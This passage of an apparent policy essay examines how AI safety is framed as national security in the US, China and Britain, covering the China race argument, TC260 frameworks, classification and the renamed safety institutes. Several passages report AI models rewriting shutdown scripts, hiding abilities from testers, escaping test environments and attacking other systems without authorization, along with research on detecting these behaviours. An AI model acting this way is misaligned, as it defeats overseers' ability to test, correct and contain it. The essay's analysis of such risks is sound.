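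None of these studies isolates the effect of a rival framing of safety. A researcher could do so by describing the same safety-testing law to all participants and varying only the reason for it. One group would read that testing helps America beat China, another that it guards against terrorists or loss of control, and a third would get no security argument. The researcher could then compare the groups' support for the law, for an agreement with China and for faster development. If the first group liked the law more but the agreement less, advocates would know roughly how much support for an agreement they lose by using the China argument. The same experiment on congressional staff would be even more useful, since they write the laws.

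### The China argument against safety rules

Opponents of AI safety rules have used the China argument most in fights over those rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it for other stated reasons, chiefly that it covered only the largest models.

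In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI Action Plan that year, and gave the race as a reason to let companies train models on copyrighted material.

These cases show that the argument is common but often fails. A White House decision is a better example of its influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in the spring of 2026 but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he issued a slightly weaker order. It set up a voluntary programme in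 which the government tests powerful new models 30 days before release, instead of the 90 days in the first version.

Trump cited China to explain a decision about safety testing, though he may have had other reasons, including pressure from companies. The next version cut the testing period by two-thirds. If thinner safety margins count as a measure of the race, this intensified it slightly. The Carnegie Endowment expects opponents of regulation to repeat the China argument against any attempt to strengthen the order or pass more lasting laws.

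The argument rests on the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice." It is true only if a lead gained through speed lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and moving faster adds more security than weaker oversight takes away.

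Abiri disputes all of this. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a lead doesn't last long. Well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to AI. Without oversight, America's enemies also get models that help people design pathogens or attack computer networks.

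### Meeting the argument on its own ground

Safety advocates who talk about China can reply to their critics that others will bring up China whether or not they do. If advocates stay silent, officials will hear only that safety helps China. Abiri shows how they might answer by leaving aside whether AI is really a race, accepting that national security matters most, and trying to show that deregulation fails by that standard.

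Reporting that China is close behind has risks. An official who learns that the gap is only 2 per cent may decide there is no time for testing, like the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, or may ask for tighter chip controls, as Anthropic does.

Whether the framing creates zero-sum thinking depends largely on whether an advocate rebuts the China argument or adopts it. Someone who points out that testing costs a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model rebuts it without making China seem more threatening. Lawfare similarly argues that American superiority in AI is useful at the margin but doesn't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology.

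Someone who says that America must make AI safe in order to beat China accepts that winning is what counts. That may persuade an official who cares only about winning, but the official will support safety only while believing that it helps America win. If an AI company's lawyers then explain that a safety test will delay a model by three months, the official may oppose the test for a reason the advocate has already accepted.

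Adopting the China argument may be unnecessary to persuade voters, since majorities in several polls want rules even if they reduce the American lead somewhat. Officials are harder to persuade, and Werner concedes that rivalry with China is "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning bipartisan support for government resources. The argument has helped to win larger defence budgets, public money for infrastructure and controls on what foreigners can buy, but it has a much weaker record of persuading Washington to restrict American AI companies.

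## AI safety within China's holistic national security concept

China restricts its AI companies more than the United States restricts its own, and the Chinese government treats these restrictions as a matter of national security. If China's security institutions can regulate AI without promising victory over a rival, American advocates of AI safety may not need to invoke competition with China. But if those institutions also hide what Chinese laboratories do, the critics' worry about secrecy applies to China too.

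### About twenty kinds of security

President Xi Jinping introduced the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观) in April 2014. He wanted officials to treat China's security problems, at home and abroad, as parts of one whole, and he named 11 fields, including the military, the economy, culture and the environment. Official lists now cover about 20 fields, including food, data, the deep sea and AI. Beyond the Horizon, a Belgian think tank, describes the concept as people-centred and led by the Party.

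China's holistic national security concept gives political security priority over other fields. The government's first white paper on national security, published in May 2025, was the State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) ("China's National Security in the New Era"). It has one section on putting political security first and another on the Communist Party's "absolute leadership" of security work. Political security means above all that the Party stays in power. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* translates a definition that makes the people's security the "guide" and political security the "root". Party theory allows no conflict between the two, because the Party claims to represent the people, but in practice they can conflict. For example, news of a dangerous fault in a Chinese model would help its users protect themselves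 but might embarrass the officials who had approved it.

The white paper also calls, in a chapter title, for strengthening security through development and pursuing development through security. On this view, falling behind in technology makes a country less secure, so an official can use the same concept to defend both a safety rule for chatbots and a subsidy for chip factories.

China's concept also frames national security in terms of rivalry. Cui (2025), in *Key role of national security stressed*, reports that the white paper accuses "anti-China forces" of trying to contain, encircle and infiltrate the country. In the same paper, the Chinese government (2025) objects to "overstretching the concept of national security", a charge that Chinese officials often make against American export controls. The complaint is awkward because China's own list of national security fields has about 20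 entries. Von Sydow (2025), in *Sources of instability*, finds the white paper specific about foreign threats but vaguer about domestic ones. He adds that Chinese white papers are tools of public communication, so this one is better evidence of Beijing's public message than of its leaders' private fears.

Securitization theory fits this system only loosely. The Copenhagen School thought of security as a step out of ordinary politics, but in China a field can stay on the security list for decades. Adding AI to the list gives ministries a standing reason to regulate it, and the Party a standing reason to supervise the ministries, without declaring an emergency.

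### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and official English translations use both. It is translated as "security" in the name of the committee that writes much of China's AI guidance, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260, 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会). It is translated as "safety" in the title of the committee's best-known document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (人工智能安全治理框架).

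Translation into Chinese removes the distinction between safety and security. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, writes of "AI safety and security". The Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), uses only 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*).

The Chinese word anquan covers both "safety" and "security", so either English translation leaves something out. Anquan problems include a factory robot that crushes a worker's hand, a chatbot that criticizes the Party, a laboratory that foreign spies have broken into, and a model that escapes from its test environment. Readers who see "AI safety" may think of the robot and the escaped model but miss the censorship, while those who see "AI security" may think of the spies but miss the accidents.

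The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which could cause trouble in negotiations. An American who hears that China wants to cooperate on AI "safety" may assume that Beijing is worried about loss of control, when it may also be worried about political speech. An American who hears "security" may suspect a military purpose that nobody intended. In English, a switch from "safety" to "security" also suggests that someone is securitizing an issue. Chinese uses the same word for both, so researchers can't measure how threatened Chinese officials feel by counting uses of anquan. Chinese speakers make their meaning clear by adding other words, such as 国家安全 (national security), 滥用 (abuse) or 失控 (loss of control), so foreign readers need to look for those words too.

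### The rules, and the dangers they address

China has no general AI law. It regulates AI through a mixture of laws, administrative measures and technical guidance, which address different dangers.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding on services offered to the public | Political content |
| National security white paper (2025) | Statement of policy | Threats to Party rule; foreign containment |
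| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Misuse or loss of control, once it has caused a serious incident |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding, but very general on AI | None in particular |
| Policy on AI agents (2026) | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Loss of control; attacks on agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Political content, misuse, foreign dependence and loss of control |

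A 2024 standard from TC260 gave priority to political content. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the standard, which covers both content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system and models able to deceive humans or copy themselves. Its rules on content are exact, requiring companies to suspend service to a user who enters forbidden prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. On deception and self-copying, companies only have to "pay close attention" to long-term risks. A company could easily show that it had followed the rule on prompts, but it would be hard to say what counts as following the rule on long-term risks.

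Since then, TC260 has written much more about loss of control. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was a general guide for governments, companies and researchers. The second version, released in September 2025, classified risks more finely and had principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the second version wasn't binding but might preview future standards and regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new laws.

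The third version came out on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers all four dangers:

- **Political content:** Attackers may trick a model into producing "illegal information", which in China includes some political speech.
- **Misuse:** People with little skill can use AI to carry out complex cyberattacks by describing in ordinary language what they want.
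- **Foreign dependence:** "Individual countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services.
- **Loss of control:** Models have rewritten shutdown scripts to keep working, hidden their abilities from testers, and broken out of test environments into real computer systems.

The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. TC260 described the problem as one that any advanced model might cause, although it could have presented it as proof of American recklessness. A few pages later, in a passage on export controls, TC260 accused unnamed countries of "maliciously" blocking the world's AI supply chain. The committee thus switched between framing AI as a shared danger and as a matter of rivalry within the same document, depending on the subject.

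TC260 also asks, in a single sentence, for prompt action against risks to "national security" and to "human survival and development". Sears saw protecting the nation and protecting humanity as competing aims. The committee doesn't say which should take priority if they conflict.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes the law's first article on AI. In it, the state promises to support research, data and computing power for AI, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. The article covers both development and anquan (safety or security) but doesn't name a specific danger, so its practical effect depends on later rules.

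Emergency planning is similarly broad. In 2025 the government revised its national emergency plan, which deals with disasters such as floods and epidemics, to include AI among the risks officials should prepare for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling that year for early warning and emergency response systems and for better "measures to forestall loss of control". The institute wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence together, so it has an interest in finding encouraging remarks, but Xi's remarks do specifically name loss of control as a danger.

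The most concrete measures concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a policy that three government bodies issued in May. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

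### Zeng on securitization in China

Jinghan Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied official statements about AI to find out why Beijing presents it as a security matter. He concluded that the central government was trying to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

Although China's government is authoritarian, it still needs to persuade the local officials and private companies it relies on. Local officials often care more about the jobs and investment that AI could bring, and companies have to make a profit. By calling AI a security matter, the leadership shows them that it is serious. In the five steps of securitization, the central government is the speaker and the audience is everyone whose effort it needs.

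Zeng found that three conditions favoured framing AI as a national security issue in China: old anxieties about the country's technological weakness, the regime's concern for its own security, and tension with other great powers. American rhetoric could directly affect that tension and might add to the anxieties about technology, but a friendlier US government would leave the Party just as worried about its hold on power. Zeng also thought the framing could backfire, because companies and researchers might turn inward and lose the foreign contacts that China's AI industry needs.

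That article appeared before ChatGPT. In a later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) found that the American chatbot had raised fears in China of losing ground to the United States and of generative AI threatening the Party's ideology and the regime. These fears call for opposite policies, because the first gives the government a reason to speed up its AI companies and the second gives it a reason to slow them down until it can control what their chatbots tell people.

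Zeng (2025) also found that Chinese strategists discussing military AI expressed considerable admiration for the United States and talked more about catching up than overtaking it. American success made these strategists anxious and sped up China's plans. This supports the idea of a race in which each side reacts to the other, but the strategists were reacting mainly to American achievements. Hostile speeches may have added to their anxiety, though Zeng's findings don't isolate that effect.

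In a 2022 book, Zeng argued that economic priorities mattered more than security in Chinese AI policy.

### Can a state regulate AI without promising victory?

China offers some support for treating AI safety as a security matter without promising to defeat a rival. In the opening principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 says that AI must always remain under human control, but doesn't argue that safer models will help China beat the United States. State media have also given space to scientists who want more caution. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), headlined "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed why safety should be the top priority in superintelligence. The newspaper added that the views in the interview weren't necessarily its own.

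China's government could regulate AI quickly because it already controlled the internet. Its regulators had spent years registering online services, inspecting companies and ordering them to delete content, and they extended these methods to chatbots when generative AI arrived. A state can therefore regulate AI as a security matter without appealing to victory in the AI race, but Congress might not be persuaded in the same way, because much of China's regulatory power comes from a censorship system that most Americans wouldn't accept.

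China has also felt pressure to catch up. The Carnegie Endowment describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy state investment and minimal regulation, when Beijing was trying to make China a world leader in AI. After ChatGPT's release, the Chinese regulator weakened its proposed AI rules. The April 2023 draft required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final version, published that July, only required them to take steps to improve the data's quality. It also explicitly exempted models that developers don't offer to the public. Many observers saw these changes as concessions to an industry that was behind its American competitors.

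Framework 3.0 has the same tension. TC260 says development and anquan deserve equal weight, but in the same passage it makes innovation the "first priority". If Chinese leaders came to believe a safety rule was losing them the lead, they could relax it without changing the holistic national security concept.

### What outsiders can check

Critics of the concept argue that it puts the regime first, limits openness and makes it harder for foreigners to verify what China is doing. The strongest evidence concerns the disclosure of incidents. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether the public would find out if agents from a Chinese laboratory attacked another company, as OpenAI's did. China's 2025 measures require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville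 adds that American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose their incidents.

A Chinese company may have less freedom to make that choice. The developer Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which it said were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, and the company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Rules from 2021 also bar companies from giving details of an undisclosed vulnerability to any foreign organization except the maker of the affected product. Colville found that technical papers from Chinese laboratories described agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. An outsider can't tell from the papers whether no such escapes have happened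 or the companies have kept them secret.

In the Indian Express interview *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules on generative AI apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service. But no rule gives independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory while it trains a model, and the rules don't clearly cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use. Such a model could still escape, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face from a test inside the company.

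In one respect, however, outsiders can check Chinese models more easily than American ones, because many Chinese laboratories publish their model weights, while American companies usually keep their best models' weights private. The Standard reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. But published weights only let people examine existing models. Under an agreement to limit the training of superintelligence, inspectors would need to know what Chinese laboratories were building next, and the holistic concept gives the Party a ready reason to refuse them entry.

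The concept explains at most part of this secrecy. Stalin's government hid its nuclear facilities without any such doctrine, and the Chinese Communist Party kept a great deal from foreigners before 2014. But the concept probably makes secrecy easier to justify and harder to challenge, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agreement with China.

### How Chinese experts read American framing

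Xiao's article shows that a Chinese expert can object to the rival framing without objecting to the national-security framing. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao writes that both place AI safety "firmly within a national security framework" and counts them among the encouraging signs that the two governments are starting to agree about the importance of AI risks.

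She worries that mistrust has grown at the same time. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". The United States restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its employees from using the model. Each government can describe its own steps as protecting computers from attack, but together these steps look very much like a security dilemma.

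Xiao recommends that the governments avoid new sanctions just before talks and tone down "narratives that frame every AI development primarily through the lens of strategic rivalry". She also criticizes Beijing, which she says hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks. This criticism makes her more persuasive than the scholars who blame only Washington.

In an earlier essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the rhetoric does damage because people who believe they are in a race put speed first and become reluctant to share information. They may also see a rival's precautions as hostile. An accident could then be especially dangerous, because a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. She gives no quantitative evidence for this, but it agrees with Jervis's account of how governments misread each other's defences.

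Chinese scholars also frame AI in terms of national rivalry. In an article CSIS translated as *A Reshaped World?*, researchers at Huaqiao University argue that leadership in AI will help decide how power is distributed in the world. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, accuse the United States of bringing AI into its armed forces, including its nuclear forces, to preserve its hegemony. They warn that this could lead to an arms race or even a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They advise China to greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces, but also to promote global rules for military AI and look for common ground with the United States. Because they are responding to American weapons, softer language from Washington might not change their view that China should strengthen its forces.

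In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University classifies countries' relations over AI by how serious a risk is and how easy it is to identify. The same two countries might compete over military systems while cooperating on something less dangerous. Qi also argues that when governments disagree about how serious a risk is, they won't be equally willing to cooperate or take precautions. The same thing happened in the hypothetical example where only Washington raised its estimate of the danger.

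### Liu Chong's proposal

At the end of September 2026, a researcher close to China's security services proposed a way to narrow such disagreements. Liu Chong directs a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. He suggested that the United States and China start by agreeing on a common vocabulary for AI risks. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, describes three questions that he wants the shared terms to answer:

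- How much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- When should developers slow down or stop training?

Liu wants the United States and China to have a minimum of risk management that would continue even if their competition got worse. He doesn't ask them to stop competing, and each could keep its industrial policy, core technology and model parameters to itself.

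Liu's last question is about more than vocabulary, because if the governments agreed on when developers should stop training a model, they would have agreed on a limit to the race. Liu would rather not draw fixed red lines, because AI changes too quickly, and prefers a system that adjusts as the risks change. That is reasonable engineering, but a flexible limit is easier to reinterpret and harder to verify than a fixed one.

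Parts of the proposal also favour China. Liu wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. According to Colville, many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests, so equal disclosure would require changes in China as well.

Liu's proposal to manage AI risks together with the Americans came from a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Earlier that month the minister, Chen Yixin, had written that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. China's security establishment evidently allows both views, though a think tank's proposal isn't government policy. The foreign ministry has said only that it is ready to continue exchanges through the new intergovernmental dialogue, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global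 governance* reported.

The two governments could build on existing unofficial talks. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since 2019, and that each has published three studies of AI terms. Work on the terms is slow. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, participants proposed 20 terms and defined nine, with each side writing its own definitions, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

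## Secrecy, exceptional rules and the narrowing of safety work

The American government also keeps secrets about AI, and critics of national-security framing expect it to keep more as rivalry with China intensifies. Their premise that framing China as a rival gives the government a justification for secrecy and exceptional rules combines claims that need separate evidence. A government could withhold information, waive its usual rules or stop studying some risks without doing the others. For example, it could test AI models more strictly than before but classify the results.

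### What classification does

When American officials classify a document, they restrict it to people who hold a security clearance and need the document for their work. Someone who passes it to a newspaper can go to prison.

Information usually becomes secret only when an official decides that it is sensitive, but information about nuclear weapons is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about how to design these weapons or make their fuel is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, unless the government releases it. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish an article, pieced together from unclassified sources, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed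 similar information.

The 1946 Act was meant to keep the bomb from enemies, but it also stopped American scientists from sharing nuclear information with Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

Classification can cause similar problems for AI safety. Suppose a US government laboratory tests whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent, finds that it can't, and classifies everything except that conclusion. An outside chemist can't check whether the questions were too easy, and another laboratory can't repeat the test. A Chinese official can't tell whether the laboratory was looking for a danger or developing a weapon, because both would involve asking the model about nerve agents.

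### Two presidential memoranda

Biden's officials anticipated that misunderstanding in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), or NSM-25. It called for classified tests of whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, and asked agencies to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development".

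NSM-25 had a long public text and a classified annex that dealt partly with adversaries' hostile uses of AI. The public text warned that the United States could lose ground to "strategic competitors", but also that AI could cause unintended harm, a danger that rivals share.

Biden's officials also divided model testing between civilian and security agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, would lead unclassified tests. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of whether models could aid cyberattacks. The Energy Department would test for nuclear dangers, using restricted data where needed, and recommend action if a model might reveal such data. These agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

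President Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), said Biden's memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". But Trump kept the practice of having a classified annex and ordered a new one within 90 days.

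In the public part of NSPM-11, Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Chinese officials can read that promise but not the memorandum's annex. The annex might limit what the United States does with AI, or it might contain plans for using AI against China, and a cautious planner in Beijing would prepare for the second possibility.

### The halt to public test results

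The clearest case of withholding came that same month at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security. CAISI kept testing models internally. Analysts told the newspaper that a civilian agency could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but that such sharing would probably end if security agencies took more control.

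This supports the critics' claim about secrecy, but not their emphasis on China. The officials worried mainly about models that can carry out cyberattacks, and the newspaper's example was Anthropic's Mythos, an American model.

The centre still published some work during the halt. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyberattack skills. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre, by then abbreviated CAISSI, was asking for public comments on draft guidance about how to run tests. But neither publication shows that the centre has resumed publishing assessments of new American models.

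Much of the secrecy around AI comes from companies rather than government classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by outside testers they choose. Even if the government declassified everything, outsiders would still depend on companies for access.

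### Do security arguments lower safety standards?

Before engineers can call a nuclear power station safe, someone has to decide how much risk the public will accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought matched the risks of everyday life, and gave designers a much stricter target.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast Starr's approach with the way governments are adopting AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Their argument has five steps:

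1. A system is safe only in relation to a limit on acceptable risk. In a democracy, engineers calculate the risk, while elected officials and regulators set the limit after public debate.
2. Nobody has set such limits for AI.
3. AI companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap by arguing that America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China.
4. They have also replaced established safety methods with looser ones that have the same names.
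5. The armed forces therefore adopt systems that would fail their usual standards, which makes the United States less secure.

Their best example of a changed name is the "safety case". Engineers use the term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. AI companies have used it for claims that, for example, a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be.

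Safety engineers put numbers on such claims. They grade protective equipment, such as an emergency shut-off, by how often it may fail when people need it. Equipment at the strictest of four levels may fail at most once in 10,000 times, and at the weakest, at most once in ten. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), from Britain's AISI, describes an early test of an AI equivalent. One model wrote computer code with deliberate flaws and a weaker model tried to find them. The weaker model failed about half the time, far more often than even the weakest level allows. The test was simple and the models are now old, so current checkers may do much better. But without an agreed limit on the failure rate, nobody can say whether they do well enough.

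Khlaaf and Myers West have good evidence that AI lacks such limits, but less evidence that arguments about China are the reason. They cite articles urging America to keep its lead, including one co-written by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These show that influential people made the argument, but not that military testers accepted more risk because of it. Their closest evidence for that link is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and Khlaaf and Myers West found few details of how that unit would carry out tests.

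Starr's career also complicates their argument, because he developed his limits during the nuclear arms race. A country can therefore compete with a dangerous rival and still have strict safety rules. But his figures were for civilian power stations, and the weapons programme was sometimes far less careful. In December 1949, workers at the government's plutonium plant in Hanford, Washington, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, partly to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. The release was kept secret from the public until 1986, which prevented the kind of public debate that Starr thought necessary.

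NSPM-11 is a newer test of the argument, with mixed results. In it, Trump tells security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". He also cancelled the guidance that went with NSM-25, including its list of forbidden uses of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

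But Trump also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He orders agencies to develop standard methods for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that Khlaaf and Myers West want. Klare (2026) concluded in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the memorandum and the executive order of the same week showed Trump taking a more cautious approach than before.

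NSPM-11 sets no numerical limit on risk and makes both speed and testing official aims. Agencies can classify their testing methods, so outsiders may struggle to find out which aim takes priority when the two conflict. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that corporate and military secrecy compound each other in this way.

Another provision moves safety decisions from companies to the government. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders don't want a supplier to switch off their software in the middle of a battle, but a company that discovered its model was behaving dangerously would need the government's agreement to fix or stop it.

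The evidence for commercial AI points the other way. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in 2025, he blamed security arguments for producing too many rules. The Department of Commerce quoted him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later, according to the Hindustan Times, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model testing to give more weight to security, while David Sacks warned that too much testing could slow companies down.

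They were arguing about the executive order that Trump had delayed and weakened after citing America's lead over China. Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks, a shared danger, led to the order's testing programme, while framing China as a rival probably helped to weaken the order.

### What the renamed institutes work on

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute (also AISI) on 14 February 2025. Critics took the new name as a sign that the government was giving up on AI safety, but the institute's work changed relatively little.

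*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from Britain's technology department (DSIT), gave the institute four subjects to test: misuse, harm to society (including bias and discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. It also stated, "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's new name, a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with defence scientists. The institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change", which was hard to reconcile with that announcement. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also wrote that the government couldn't ignore risks "from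 the models themselves".

An experiment from before the change shows the kind of work the institute gave up. In 2024 AISI reported asking a language model for career advice for imaginary teenagers. The model recommended that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13 per cent of the time when they were less affluent. Millions of people could receive such advice without the involvement of a hostile state or criminal, so a security institute has little reason to study it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

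Loss of control had a very different fate. AISI has published a steady stream of work on it since the renaming, including:

- a test of whether models can copy themselves to other computers (April 2025);
- free software for experiments on controlling AI systems that might disobey (October 2025);
- a comparison of ten ways to detect models that hide their abilities (December 2025);
- a test of whether agents can break out of the closed environments in which researchers run them (March 2026);
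- a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research (April 2026);
- an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out an attack that nobody had authorized (October 2026).

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for alignment research. A ministerial answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), put the fund at up to £27 million. The institute can treat loss of control as a security problem without naming a rival, because AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the danger as one to "our collective security".

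AISI also continued some research on society, including studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters and how they affect productivity at work. But none of the titles or summaries on its list since the renaming concerns discrimination by class, sex or race.

The American case is harder to judge. CAISI's name doesn't contain the word "security", and Lutnick presented the change as a victory for innovation. FedScoop described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". Under NSM-25, the old institute was supposed to test for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting on their own, as well as for bias and threats to free expression. The Commerce Department's examples of CAISI's new priorities included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not AI systems acting on their own.

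The department also gave the centre work that reflects the rival framing. One purpose of the centre's agreements with AI companies is to understand "the state of international AI competition", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In 2025 the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and measured, among other things, how often they repeated the Communist Party's claims.

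By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre was still doing the testing and research it had begun under Biden. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, so it has the expertise to study loss of control. But it had roughly a sixth of AISI's funding and less than a third of its staff. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models credited AISI with discovering several weaknesses but didn't credit CAISI with any.

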